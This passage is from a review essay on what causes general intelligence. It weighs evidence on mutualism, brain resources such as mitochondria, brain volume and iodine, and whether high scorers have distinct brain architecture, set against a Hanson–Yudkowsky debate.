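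Psychologists also dispute whether schooling raises g or only particular skills. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a larger set of tests at about 70. A model in which education raised scores on particular tests fitted the data better than one in which it raised all scores by raising g. Magnus Carlsson and colleagues found something similar that year among Swedish men, who took military tests on effectively random dates. Ten extra days of school raised scores on knowledge tests by about 1% of a standard deviation but did not raise scores on logic or spatial tests.

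Both results count against the idea that schooling raises a single capacity that every test uses. They are less of a problem for mutualism, which predicts that the skills children practise will improve most, with smaller and slower gains in other skills. Ten days is too short for those slower gains to appear. In the Scottish study, they had decades to appear, so a purely local effect would be hard to explain under mutualism, though one sample cannot rule out a weak general effect.

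### Early and heritable g

If abilities become correlated by helping each other, the correlations should be weak in infancy and grow stronger. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a study by Susan Rose and colleagues, who found that infants' test scores were much less correlated at 7 and 12 months than older children's usually are. Nancy Bayley reported in 1949 that test scores in the first three years had essentially no correlation with scores at 18. The model explains this too, since early scores depend on starting levels and growth speeds, which don't affect the resting state.

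But Kievit and colleagues also cite Gilles Gignac's finding that the general factor is about equally strong from the age of two and a half to ten. Van der Maas and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty and showed that slightly stronger links, of 0.065 instead of 0.05, make the correlations appear very early and then stay stable. With sixteen abilities, however, links of 0.065 imply that adult abilities correlate at 0.99, far above any correlation in real test batteries. A better answer might be that tests for toddlers differ too much from later tests for a fair comparison.

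Heritability is less of a problem. Suppose genes account for 60% of the variance in every limit, and each limit has its own genes. Since g depends on the total of the limits, genes will also account for 60% of the variance in g. Heritability will also rise during childhood, as studies find it does, if genes affect the limits more than they affect the starting levels.

Mutualism can therefore explain the family evidence that assortative mating cannot. A girl who inherits a higher verbal limit than her brother will develop better verbal ability, which will improve her spatial ability, so the differences between siblings will correlate across tests. One twin's vocabulary will predict the other's spatial skill better in identical twins than in fraternal twins, because identical twins share the genes behind both limits. A genetic variant that directly affects only one limit will indirectly affect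 scores on every test.

Tests with higher loadings on g tend to be more heritable. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by letting the genetic parts of the limits correlate slightly, at between 0.01 and 0.09, and they acknowledge that correlated limits undermine the idea of mutualism. Because these correlations are so weak, the links still account for most of the correlation between abilities, but even this version of the theory includes a small common cause.

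### Links as a feature of design

Mutualism supports Hanson's doubts about a common cause, but it gives less support to his position on whether better designs exist. The links between abilities are part of a mind's architecture. Because everyone in the model has the same links, differences in IQ are not evidence of what stronger links would do.

In the sixteen-ability simulation, links of 0.05 raise each ability to about four times its own limit on average, and links of 0.06 would raise it to ten times. At about 0.067, growth would never stop, which van der Maas and colleagues call unrealistic, so the equation is too simple to take these figures literally. Still, it shows how a small change that helps every skill support the others could greatly improve a mind, as Yudkowsky expected of architectural insights. No one can infer from g whether such a change is possible in a brain, or in an AI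 system whose skills support one another during training.

The same equation can also produce g with no mutual help. Van der Maas and colleagues set every link to zero and let the limits correlate at 0.5, as they might if one biological resource affected all of them. The abilities again correlated at about 0.5, and again a single factor fitted.

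## Could one brain resource raise or lower every ability?

Hanson's third suggestion is that people differ in their supply of something that every ability needs. Hanson called it "an overall brain chemistry resource parameter" and did not say what it might be. Van der Maas and colleagues' last simulation is a mathematical version of this suggestion, in which abilities never help one another but their limits correlate.

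The idea goes back to Spearman. Savi, van der Maas and colleagues (2020), in *Mitochondrial Functioning ≠ General Intelligence*, distinguish the statistical g he discovered in 1904 from the psychological g he speculated about in 1927. By then he thought of specific abilities as engines and g as the "mental energy" that powers them, and he hoped physiologists would one day find this energy.

### What a shared resource predicts

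If a resource explains g, people must differ in how much of it they have. The resource should also correlate most strongly with the tests that have the highest loadings on g. If it affects tests only through g, then:

correlation between test and resource = test's loading × correlation between g and resource

Suppose a resource correlates with g at 0.5. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 on g should correlate with the resource at 0.4, and a digit-recall test with a loading of 0.5 should correlate with it at 0.25.

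The same arithmetic gives the share of the positive manifold that a resource could explain. Two tests that each load on g at 0.6 correlate with each other at 0.36. If each correlates with the resource at 0.3, the resource contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a quarter of 0.36. In general, the share is the square of the correlation between g and the resource, so a resource that explained nearly all of g would have to correlate with it at nearly 1.

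Finally, changing a person's supply of the resource should change many abilities at once, again in proportion to their loadings, and this prediction is the least likely to hold by chance.

### Cellular energy

In 2018, the psychologist David Geary took Spearman's energy metaphor literally. Mitochondria are the structures inside cells that produce most of their ATP, the molecule that powers nearly everything a cell does. In *Mitochondria as the Linchpin of General Intelligence*, Geary (2019) argues that their efficiency is the most basic biological cause of differences in g. Inefficient mitochondria would weaken neurons, then the local networks those neurons form, and then the long-range networks that connect different parts of the brain. Since every organ needs mitochondria, the theory would also explain why people with higher IQs tend to be healthier and live longer.

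In *Mitochondrial Functions, Cognition, and the Evolution of Intelligence*, a reply to his critics, Geary (2020) says we cannot yet determine how much of g this explains.

His evidence comes mostly from counts of mitochondrial DNA, which roughly indicate how many working mitochondria a cell has. In a study of 1,067 people, the count stayed level until about age 48 and then fell, and older people with higher counts did better on mental tests. Two other studies of older adults found correlations of 0.33 and 0.46 between the count and scores on the tests each study used. These results may have more to do with ageing than with why one healthy 25-year-old outscores another. Many of the studies also used blood cells, and nobody knows how well counts from blood reflect those in the brain.

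In a study of identical twins who shared a placenta, the twin with more mitochondrial DNA in the cord blood tended to have a higher IQ 8 to 15 years later (correlation 0.41). Genes and family background cannot explain a difference between identical twins. But a twin who gets more than half of the mother's supplies gets more of everything, so the extra mitochondrial DNA may only be a sign of better nourishment.

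Critics have raised several objections:

- **Inheritance.** Children get their mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers, so Schubert and Hagemann (2020), in *The Evidence for Geary's Theory on the Role of Mitochondrial Functioning*, expected children's IQs to resemble their mothers' more than their fathers'. In 2,202 parent–child pairs, the correlations were 0.30 for mothers and 0.31 for fathers. Geary has a good answer to this. Mitochondrial DNA contains only 37 genes, whereas more than 1,000 genes that support mitochondria are in the cell nucleus and come from both parents.

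- **Genetics.** Ujma and Kovacs (2020), in *The Mitochondrial Theory of g Is Incompatible with Genetic Evidence*, point out that the variants associated with g mostly affect how neurons develop and connect, whereas mitochondria are in almost every kind of cell. Geary replies that such studies may detect these direct influences more easily than indirect ones. He also cites an analysis in which the variant most likely to affect intelligence belonged to a gene for a mitochondrial enzyme.

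- **Other organs.** Matzel, Crawford and Sauce (2020), in *Déjà vu All Over Again*, ask why cleverer people don't run faster, since muscles need mitochondria too. They also note that the heart and kidneys use more energy per gram than the brain. Geary answers that evolution can shape running and thinking separately, at levels above the mitochondria. That may be true, but it also weakens the claim that mitochondria are what limits most people.

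- **Loadings.** Repeating digits backwards has a higher loading on g than repeating them forwards. Ujma and Kovacs say that Geary must explain why the backward version needs more energy, because otherwise "needs more energy" is just another name for a high loading.

Geary explains the loadings by proposing that energy matters most in long, complex tasks that use many parts of the brain, much as a stress test reveals heart problems that a stroll does not. This explanation fits the digit tests but, like process overlap theory, has trouble with vocabulary tests, which take little effort. To account for those, he would have to say that energy limited how many words people learned as children, which no one has measured.

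Matzel and colleagues have some sympathy for Geary, because Matzel once made a similar proposal. About twenty years earlier, he had suggested that intelligence depended on SV2, a protein that helps neurons release their chemical signals, but his group found no differences in SV2 between quick-learning and slow-learning animals. They argue that every thought requires dozens of brain components, and any of them can seem like a plausible cause of g.

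### Glucose use

In 1988, Richard Haier and colleagues scanned eight men doing a hard version of Raven's pattern puzzles and measured how much glucose each brain used. The men whose brains used less glucose did better, with correlations between glucose use and score from −0.44 to −0.84 depending on the brain area. Haier called this neural efficiency. It is the opposite of what we would expect if able people thought better because their brains had more fuel to burn.

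Eight people are far too few to measure a correlation, and the later evidence is mixed. Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink reviewed it in 2009 and found that able people's brains tend to be less active on easy and moderate tasks, but often not on hard ones. The lower activity may simply be because able people find most tasks easier.

The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. In 1992 Haier's group scanned men before and after several weeks of practice at the computer game Tetris. The men's scores rose about sevenfold, and their brains used less glucose. Practice had presumably taught them better routines, which Hanson would call a change of content. Similarly, a laptop can use less power by running a better search program. Low glucose use is therefore poor evidence for a resource, since a difference in either content or architecture could produce it.

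Gargus and Haier (2025) return to brain metabolism in *Toward a Molecular Biology of Human Intelligence* and connect it with newer genetic findings, but they don't claim to have established a mechanism.

### Speed and white matter

One candidate is processing speed, which would be like a laptop's clock speed, and people with higher IQs react slightly faster. In a 2008 review of 172 studies and more than 53,000 people, Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon found an average correlation of about 0.24 between intelligence and speed on simple tasks. Even if that correlation arose entirely because speed affects g, speed would explain only about 6% of the variation in g. Some correlations are higher. Among 900 Scots in their mid-fifties, Deary and colleagues reported 0.31 when people pressed a button as soon as they saw a signal, and 0.49 when they had to choose among four buttons.

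Matzel and colleagues doubt that raw mental speed is responsible. Low scorers' fastest reactions are about as fast as high scorers', but low scorers also have more very slow reactions, which raise their average reaction time. That pattern looks more like wandering attention than slow processing, which should slow every reaction.

Speed has one strong result in its favor. In 2017 Anna-Lena Schubert, Dirk Hagemann and Gidon Frischkorn timed brain waves in 122 people and estimated that the speed of the later waves, which follow the brain's first response to a signal, accounted for about 80% of the differences in g. No other candidate has accounted for nearly as much. But the sample was small, and the estimate depends on a statistical model that removes measurement error.

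The same researchers then tried to change speed directly. In *Faster, but not smarter* (2018), they gave people nicotine, which sped up their processing but did not improve their scores on an intelligence test. Nicotine's effects are small and brief, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result suggests that something else causes both fast brain waves and high intelligence.

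White matter may be such a resource. It consists of the long fibres that connect different parts of the brain, and a fatty coating called myelin makes signals travel faster along them. Brain scans can estimate its condition from the way water moves along the fibres. Lars Penke and colleagues did this in a 2012 study of 420 Scots aged about 73. People whose fibres were in good condition in one part of the brain tended to have good fibres elsewhere, so white matter has something like a general factor of its own. Their measures of this factor accounted for 10% of the variance in g, apparently because people with better fibres processed information faster.

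This result, found in 73-year-olds, may not hold for younger people. Small strokes and high blood pressure damage white matter and also lower test scores, so they could produce a correlation at 73 that doesn't exist at 25. In the UK Biobank, a large British health study, Simon Cox and colleagues (2019) combined several measures of the whole brain, including its size and the condition of its white matter. Together these accounted for 13.6% of the variance in g among older participants and 5.4% among middle-aged ones.

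### Brain volume

The best-documented candidate is brain volume. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015) estimated its correlation with IQ at 0.24. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates, and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) found the same correlation across 86 studies and more than 26,000 people. The correlation was stronger for tests with higher loadings on g, as we would expect if the abilities shared a resource.

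The true correlation could be somewhat higher than 0.24. Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates argue in *Brain volume and intelligence* that this figure comes from a mixture of healthy people and patients, and that many studies used short or poor IQ tests. They put the correlation at about 0.4 for the best tests. Cox and colleagues found 0.28 in a much larger sample. With a correlation between 0.24 and 0.4, brain volume could explain 6 to 16% of the variance in g if it were purely a cause.

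These figures come from comparisons of unrelated people, so other explanations are possible. Richer parents may feed their children better and also send them to better schools. Or clever people may have married large-brained people for generations, which would connect the two traits in the way height and IQ are partly connected.

Comparing siblings rules out both explanations. Siblings grow up in the same home, and the random inheritance of genes breaks up the associations that mating creates. If the sibling with the larger brain still tends to score higher, something must connect brain size and IQ within each person.

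Small earlier studies, with fewer than 100 people each, had found no link between siblings' brain or head size and their IQs. A study of 28,992 children aged 4 and 7 did find that siblings with larger heads had higher IQs, though the correlation within families was only 57% as strong as the one between families. Some of those children may have had larger heads and higher IQs because they were maturing faster than their siblings. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, used brain scans of 1,022 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American study that recruited many twins and siblings. Within families, brain volume and intelligence correlated at 0.18 after a correction for measurement error. In a second sample of 2,698 people from Minnesota, which used head circumference instead of scans, the correlation was 0.19. Differences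 between families therefore account for some of the usual correlation between brain size and intelligence, but probably not most of it.

A sibling result doesn't prove that a larger brain raises intelligence. An illness could stunt one child's brain and separately disrupt her learning, or years of mental effort might enlarge the brain. Lee and Morris (2025) describe a genetic test that helps rule out these explanations. If a larger brain raises intelligence, every variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ, but many variants could raise IQ without affecting brain size. All 24 of the variants most strongly associated with brain volume affected IQ in the same direction. Of the 243 variants most strongly associated with IQ, only 151 (62%) affected volume in the same direction.

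If the directions were random, all 24 would match about once in 17 million tries. But Lee and Morris warn that the match becomes less perfect as larger studies add more variants. They suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. In that case the real cause could matter more than volume does. For example, if volume correlated with the real cause at 0.5, and with g at 0.25 only because of that cause, the cause would correlate with g at 0.5 and explain a quarter of the variance in g.

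The connection seems specific to the brain rather than to body size in general. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* reports that genetic variants linked to a larger head in infancy are also linked to higher test scores, but it reports no evidence that birth weight or length affects intelligence.

Brain volume is still a poor measure of intelligence. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, yet the sexes have almost the same average IQ. Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues also caution against treating differences in brain size as differences in intelligence. Comparisons between species raise further problems.

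### When one chemical goes wrong

Some medical conditions come close to the experiment needed to test Hanson's suggestion, because a single chemical changes and doctors can observe the effect on the whole mind.

Iodine is the most important example. The thyroid gland needs it to make hormones that control how a baby's brain grows, including where neurons settle and how their fibres gain myelin. In 2005 Ming Qian and colleagues pooled Chinese studies and found that children in areas with severe iodine deficiency scored about 12 IQ points lower than children in areas with enough iodine. Iodine-deficient areas are often poor and remote, which may account for part of the gap.

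A better test came from the United States, where salt companies began adding iodine in 1924. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil compared people born before and after the change, in regions with more and less natural iodine. They estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. But they had no IQ scores, and inferred the gain from the branch of the army to which each recruit was assigned.

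Phenylketonuria is a more extreme case. People who inherit it lack a working enzyme for breaking down phenylalanine, a component of protein. Phenylalanine then builds up and interferes with the brain's development. Most people with the condition have an IQ below 50 if untreated, but in the normal range if they start a special diet soon after birth. Among treated children, Susan Waisbren and colleagues (2007) found that each additional 100 micromoles of phenylalanine per litre of blood during childhood was associated with an IQ 1.3 to 3.1 points lower.

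Both conditions show that one chemical can lower a wide range of abilities in a brain whose genetic plan is otherwise normal. They don't show that ordinary differences in IQ have the same kind of cause, because a disruption severe enough to impair every ability may not explain why some healthy people score higher than others.

### Do all the tests move together?

If a deficiency lowers g, treating it should raise scores most on the tests with the highest g loadings. In 2006 Michael Zimmermann and colleagues gave either iodine or a placebo to 310 iodine-deficient Albanian children aged 10 to 12. After 24 weeks, the treated children did better on four of seven tests, including Raven's puzzles and a search for matching symbols. Rosie Gordon and colleagues ran a similar trial in 2009 with 184 mildly deficient children in New Zealand. Iodine raised scores on two reasoning tests, but not on symbol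 search or a test of working memory. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, or about three IQ points.

The gains were broad but uneven, and the two trials disagreed about symbol search. Part of this variation is probably chance, since a small true gain will be statistically significant on some tests and not on others. In 2014 James Flynn, Jan te Nijenhuis and Daniel Metzen pooled a few small studies of iodine-deficient children and found that the tests with higher loadings on g did not show larger deficits. The result was similar for traumatic brain injury, which also lowers many abilities.

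Phenylketonuria also affects some abilities more than others. In 2007, Jennifer Moyle and colleagues reviewed studies of teenagers and adults who had followed the diet since infancy. They found that processing speed, attention and self-control were among the abilities still affected.

A shared resource can therefore affect many abilities without affecting them in proportion to their loadings on g. The samples are small, and a test battery has only a dozen or so loadings to compare, so the studies could have missed a weak relationship. But if g were a single resource, the relationship should have been strong.

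### Giving healthy people more

Hanson's suggestion is about ordinary differences between people, most of whom have no obvious deficiency. If a resource limits them, a larger supply should help.

Creatine is a good candidate because cells use it to replace ATP quickly when demand is high. In 2003 Caroline Rae and colleagues gave it for six weeks to 45 vegetarians, who get little creatine from food, and saw large improvements on Raven's puzzles and on repeating digits backwards. Schubert and Hagemann found no convincing benefit in other studies of healthy young adults. One showed no effect, and in another the groups differed in intelligence from the start.

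A larger trial did not confirm this apparent case of correcting a deficit. In 2023 Julia Sandkühler and colleagues gave creatine to 123 people, about half of them vegetarians, and used the same two tests. The estimated gains were equivalent to about one IQ point on Raven's puzzles and 2.5 on backward digits. Neither was statistically significant, and vegetarians gained no more than meat eaters. Chen Xu and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 16 trials found benefits for memory and speed but none for overall cognitive function.

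Creatine may also be a weak test of the idea, because little of it reaches the brain. In a small 1999 study, Peter Dechent and colleagues gave volunteers 20 grams a day, four times Rae's dose, for four weeks, and their brain creatine rose by only about 9%.

Resveratrol, a compound in red wine, partly avoids this problem. It measurably increases blood flow in the brain, yet Schubert and Hagemann report that several studies found no mental benefit in healthy young adults. Iodine seems similarly limited. Sueppong Gowachirapant and colleagues (2017) gave it to mildly deficient pregnant women in India and Thailand, and at age five or six their children scored no higher than children whose mothers took a placebo.

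Correcting a severe shortage therefore helps much more than adding to an adequate supply. Geary accepts that modern food and medicine may hide mitochondrial differences that mattered to our ancestors. If so, mitochondria explain less of the variation in g among well-nourished people, who took most of the tests that established the positive manifold.

### One resource or several?

No single resource fits the evidence for g. Brain volume meets more of the criteria than any other candidate, because it correlates with IQ between siblings and correlates more strongly with tests that load highly on g. But with a correlation of 0.25, it would explain only about a sixteenth of the variance in g. Explaining all of it would take sixteen independent resources of that strength, and the known candidates are not independent. In Cox and colleagues' data, measures of brain size and tissue quality together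 explained less than 14% of the variance in g, even in older people.

Deary, Harris and colleagues are equally cautious in the most recent assessment, *Those Evenings of the Brain* (2025). They are not sure there is enough evidence for mitochondria, brain metabolism or any other favoured cause, and they can't say how much of the variation such causes would explain. Even so, they are impressed by how well a measure as crude as brain volume predicts ability. They expect the full account to involve very large numbers of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect.

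Hanson's third suggestion is more plausible if many brain resources are involved instead of one. Many properties of the brain affect most kinds of thinking, such as the number of neurons, the condition of their fibres and the supply of hormones during growth. People who have more of these in their favour would do better on most tests, and g would partly reflect the combined effect. Mental tests would still have common causes, but there would be many of them, each with a small effect.

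This result is mixed for Yudkowsky's side. More neurons or better-insulated fibres are hardware improvements, whose nearest equivalent in an AI system is more computing power, so they give no reason to expect powerful new architectures. But current brain measurements leave most of g unexplained, and correlations with size and speed cannot rule out that some of the rest comes from differences in how brains are organised.

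## Do high scorers have a brain feature that others lack?

Known differences in brain size, speed and chemistry leave most of g unexplained, so some of it could come from how people's brains are organised. Hanson thought there was "little reason to believe" that high-IQ people have an architectural feature that low-IQ people lack. Later in *Debating Yudkowsky* he made the point more firmly. He answered the argument that chimpanzees cannot work as scientists by saying that people with low IQs can't do society's most demanding jobs either, and that we have "no reason to believe" they lack some special architecture.

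Hanson gave no evidence for this, but it is fairly clear what would count against him. Researchers might find a genetic variant or brain circuit that only high scorers have. Scores might fall into two separate groups, as they could if some people had an extra brain feature. Or high scorers might solve problems by a method nobody else can use.

### Looking for a break in the scores

The bell curve of IQ scores is poor evidence either way, because test makers convert raw scores to fit it. Even unconverted scores could hide a large difference. If half the population had a feature that raised IQ, and scores within each half followed a bell curve, the combined curve would have two peaks only when the averages differed by more than twice the standard deviation within each half. With an overall standard deviation of 15, that requires a gap of more than 21 points, so a feature that added 15 points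 would still produce a curve with one peak.

Comparing relatives is a more sensitive test. If many small influences make someone score low, the person's siblings should also score below average, because they share many of those influences. If the cause is a single accident, such as a new mutation, the siblings should score about average. In 2016 Abraham Reichenberg and colleagues found that siblings of people with mild intellectual disability had below-average IQs, while siblings of people with severe disability had IQs close to average. So low scores near the bottom of the range have a different kind of cause.

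Nobody has found a similar break among the highest scorers. In 2015 Nicholas Shakeshaft and colleagues looked for one in the test scores of three million Swedish conscripts, including 360,000 pairs of brothers and 9,000 pairs of twins. They concluded that high ability has the same genetic and environmental causes as ordinary differences in ability.

### A general factor in the genes

In a genome-wide association study, researchers test millions of places where people's DNA differs to see whether each variant goes with higher or lower scores. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, did this for seven tests in UK Biobank, with 11,263 to 331,679 people per test. They estimated the genetic correlation between each pair of tests, then ran a factor analysis on these correlations, much as Spearman's successors do with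 correlations between scores.

All 21 genetic correlations were positive. They averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the scores themselves. A single genetic factor accounted for 58.4% of the genetic variance in the tests, whereas ordinary g accounted for 26.5% of the variance in scores. Both figures varied a great deal from test to test:

| Test | Genetic g's share of genetic variance | Ordinary g's share of score variance |
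|---|---|---|
| Joining numbers and letters in alternating order | 95% | 59% |
| Rearranging a tower | 73% | 24% |
| Matching symbols to digits | 69% | 39% |
| Completing abstract patterns | 68% | 25% |
| Verbal and numerical reasoning | 51% | 26% |
| Remembering pairs of cards | 42% | 7% |
| Reaction time | 9% | 5% |

The genetic figures are higher partly because luck on the day of the test weakens the correlations between scores but not the genetic correlations. They are also shares of only the variance that common variants explain, which was 12.2% of the variance in scores on the average test. The genetic factor therefore accounted for 7.7% of the variance in scores.

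A single factor fits less well when there are more tests. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* used twelve tests from the same database. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually hope for at least 0.95, one factor scored 0.71 and three correlated factors scored 0.96. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* also analyzed twelve tests. It extracts a single genetic factor as a cautious way to capture as much as possible of what the tests share, but notes that a hierarchy would fit best. The genetic correlations therefore have roughly the structure psychologists had already found in the test scores, with broad abilities below a general factor.

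We would expect that overlap if one cause influenced every test, but mutualism and assortative mating can also produce genetic correlations. De la Fuente and colleagues accept that their results cannot settle what causes the positive manifold.

### Many small effects

The size of the individual effects matters more for Hanson's claim than the overlap does. De la Fuente and colleagues linked 30 stretches of DNA to the genetic factor. They checked whether each variant affected the seven tests in proportion to the tests' genetic loadings, as it should if it acts through g. Three of the 30 failed the check and are probably false discoveries. A variant in APOE, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease, failed because it had no detectable effect on verbal and numerical reasoning, a test on which older people in the database do about as well as younger ones.

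Larger samples have turned up more genetic variants, but not more powerful ones. *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* is one example. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues found 3,952 variants associated with years of education, a rough stand-in for ability, in a sample of about three million people. Each copy of a typical variant was associated with about a week and a half of extra schooling.

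A common genetic switch for high ability would have been much easier to find than any of these. The sample that researchers need to detect a variant is roughly:

people needed = 30 ÷ share of the variance that the variant explains

If half the population carried a genetic variant that raised IQ by 10 points, it would explain (10 ÷ 15)² × ¼, or 11%, of the variance in IQ, and a study of about 270 people would probably detect it. A study of 300,000 people can detect variants that explain 0.01% of the variance, which is about 0.2 IQ points per copy for a variant carried on half of all chromosomes. Several studies of that size have been done, so a variant with a 10-point effect would have been found.

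This rules out a single common gene, but many small genetic effects can add up to an all-or-nothing result. In cleft lip, for example, many genes influence how fast the parts of a baby's face grow towards each other, but the parts either join or they don't. A brain circuit could form in the same way. Yudkowsky's argument that evolution cannot keep complex machinery in only half of a species makes this less likely, but it doesn't exclude a simple structure that everyone has the genes for but only some people develop.

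A powerful variant could also be too rare for these studies to detect. In 2016 Sarah Spain and colleagues looked for one by comparing 1,409 people with IQs above 170 with 3,253 people from the general population. They found no protein-altering variant reliably associated with extremely high intelligence. If anything, the very intelligent group had fewer rare variants than expected, which suggests such variants are usually harmful.

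Most known rare genetic variants with large effects on mental ability lower it. In 2023 Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues studied the protein-coding DNA of nearly half a million adults and identified eight genes in which rare damaging variants lowered mental ability. Some of these genes are also involved in developmental disorders. It is unsurprising that harmful variants are more common, since a random change to a complicated system is much more likely to damage it than to improve it. Some high scorers may owe part of their advantage to having few damaging variants, rather than to a brain feature that others lack.

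### Damage to shared brain areas

Brain scans are a more direct way to look for an extra part. In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 imaging studies and proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory, which attributes differences in intelligence mainly to areas at the front of the brain and towards the top and back, and to the fibres between them. *Brain Structural Networks Associated with Intelligence and Visuomotor Ability* notes that more than 40% of the structural studies linked both areas to intelligence. That is respectable support for a theory built on small samples, but many of the studies did not find both links.

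Studies of brain damage have produced similar findings. Jan Gläscher and colleagues (2010) mapped injuries in 241 patients and found that g was lower in those with damage to a fairly limited set of frontal and parietal areas and the fibres connecting them. In the same year, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found in 80 patients that reasoning declined in proportion to the amount of damage within such a network, while damage elsewhere had little effect.

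Patients with brain damage show that reasoning depends on certain areas, but healthy people with low scores have those areas too. The effects of damage therefore don't show that high scorers have an additional brain area.

### How brains are wired

Since about 2010, researchers have increasingly treated the brain as a network and measured the connections between regions. The largest such study is a preprint by Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026). *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* used white matter scans of 38,824 British adults to compare 818 connections among 85 regions. Depending on the measure, 40 to 53% of the connections were related to g, and these were spread over every lobe of the brain. The average association for a single connection was tiny, between 0.03 and 0.05.

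Buchanan and colleagues then combined all 818 connections into one score and used it to predict g in 18,642 people they had set aside for testing. The highest correlation was 0.26, or about 7% of the variance. It came from estimates of the number of fibres, which largely reflect brain volume (the two correlate at 0.80). Measures of the fibres' condition, which hardly depend on volume, gave a correlation of at most about 0.18, or 3% of the variance.

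This pattern doesn't seem to come from one special circuit. But the study was poorly suited to finding a circuit that only some people have, because Buchanan and colleagues kept only connections that appeared consistently in all three samples.

Aron Barbey and his colleagues have a more ambitious theory, in which g depends on how the whole network is organised. A 2022 report from the University of Illinois, *Study*, describes their earlier work with 297 students, in which they emphasised weak connections as a source of flexibility. Wilcox, Hemmatian and colleagues (2026), in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome*, tested the theory on 831 young adults by combining maps of their white matter with recordings of brain activity at rest. As Petrova (2026) explains in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*, models that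 used the whole brain predicted g better than models that used any single network. In people with higher scores:

- the connections that best predicted g included weak ones that ran over long distances;
- some regions were better placed to push the brain into states that are hard to reach;
- the network was more "small-world", meaning that it had tightly knit local clusters but also short routes between distant regions.

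If these findings hold up, they describe how the brain is organised, not just how much of something it has. However, the small-world result conflicts with a study of 5,937 children and 847 adults by Fiona Molloy, Chandra Sripada and colleagues, which Petrova (2026) reports in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*. Measures of individual regions predicted ability, but no measure of the whole network did, including its small-world character. The adults came from the same American project as Wilcox and colleagues' participants, so the disagreement probably comes more from the methods than from the people studied. Molloy and colleagues used only resting activity, without white matter.

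*Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* covers more than 2,000 people in four data sets. It reports no link between g and either the efficiency or the small-world character of the network, and no regional link that replicated. The finding about hard-to-reach states should also be read cautiously, because *Structural and dynamic functional controllability* reports that different measures of this kind of control overlap too much for researchers to tie each one to a particular kind of intelligence.

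None of these studies found a brain part that high scorers have and others lack, and one came fairly close to checking. Hilger, Ekman and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligence is associated with the modular structure of intrinsic brain networks*, divided the brains of 309 people into modules, groups of regions that work closely together. More intelligent people had neither more modules nor larger ones, and they had the same proportions of different types of hub. But the way particular regions connected to the rest of the brain did vary with intelligence.

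### A groove that some children lack

The nearest thing to a counterexample is a small groove in the front of the brain. Willbrand, Voorhies and colleagues (2022), in *Presence or absence of a prefrontal sulcus is linked to reasoning performance*, examined scans of 72 children and teenagers and found that 12 lacked one part of this groove on the left side. When the researchers compared these 12 with 36 others of similar age who had that part, the 36 scored 3.7 points higher on a test of abstract patterns, a substantial difference given that scores in the whole group had a standard deviation of 6.

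The groove is a better candidate than most because people either have it or lack it, and because its presence predicted reasoning better than its size did. Grooves of this kind also form before birth, so schooling cannot have produced it. The same research group later reported a similar result in adults aged 22 to 36. But *Cognitive insights from tertiary sulci in prefrontal cortex* (Voorhies, Miller and colleagues, 2021) had already linked reasoning to the depth of several nearby grooves, and depth is a matter of degree.

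Twelve children are very few, and the result depends on how well the analysis adjusted for age, since those without the groove were typically about three years younger. More importantly for Hanson, the groove had no detectable relation to processing speed or working memory, and a feature that affects only reasoning cannot explain why scores on all kinds of tests are correlated. Five out of six of the children had the groove, so most people with average or low scores must have it too.

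Willbrand and colleagues suggest that the groove may indicate more efficient connections beneath it. If so, it would be a visible sign of the same graded differences in wiring that other researchers measure directly.

### Different ways of solving a problem

High scorers could also have the same brain parts as everyone else but use a different procedure. In 1990 Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell wrote two computer programs that solved Raven's pattern puzzles. One solved 23 of 34 puzzles, about as many as the median student they tested, and the other solved 32, about as many as the best students. The better program could find a more abstract kind of rule, and it had an extra component that kept track of its goals.

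That component is the kind of architectural addition Yudkowsky needed, since it turns an average solver into an excellent one. But Carpenter and her colleagues built it into the program themselves, so the programs show only that such a difference could account for the scores. The students might instead have differed only in how many goals they could keep in mind at once.

Studies of how people solve such puzzles have found that high scorers more often work out what the missing piece should look like before checking the possible answers, while low scorers more often go through the answers and eliminate them. The two groups overlap, though, and people who start with the better strategy often switch to elimination when a puzzle becomes hard.

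People can also learn some of what high scorers do. In 2015 Patrick Loesche, Jennifer Wiley and Marcus Hasselhorn explained the rules behind Raven's puzzles to students before the test, and the students' scores rose. Hanson counted routines and strategies as content, and a routine learned from a short explanation clearly qualifies.

### Is graded wiring architecture?

Hanson asked whether high scorers have a brain feature that low scorers lack. The best objection is that a brain can be better organised without having anything extra. Suppose two laptops have identical chips, but one has a much wider connection between its memory and processor. Their parts lists would match, but an engineer would say that the two machines have different architectures.

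Some evidence suggests that high scorers' brains have a feature that others lack. *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing* reports recordings of brain activity made during the test. A region's total connectedness was unrelated to scores, but people did better if certain frontal and parietal regions connected to a wider variety of other systems. A difference in a resource parameter should show up in total connectedness, so this result looks more like a difference in organisation. It also fits the genetic evidence that variants associated with g mostly affect how neurons develop and connect. In van der Maas and colleagues' equations, a small change in the strength of the links between abilities had a very large effect on all of those abilities.

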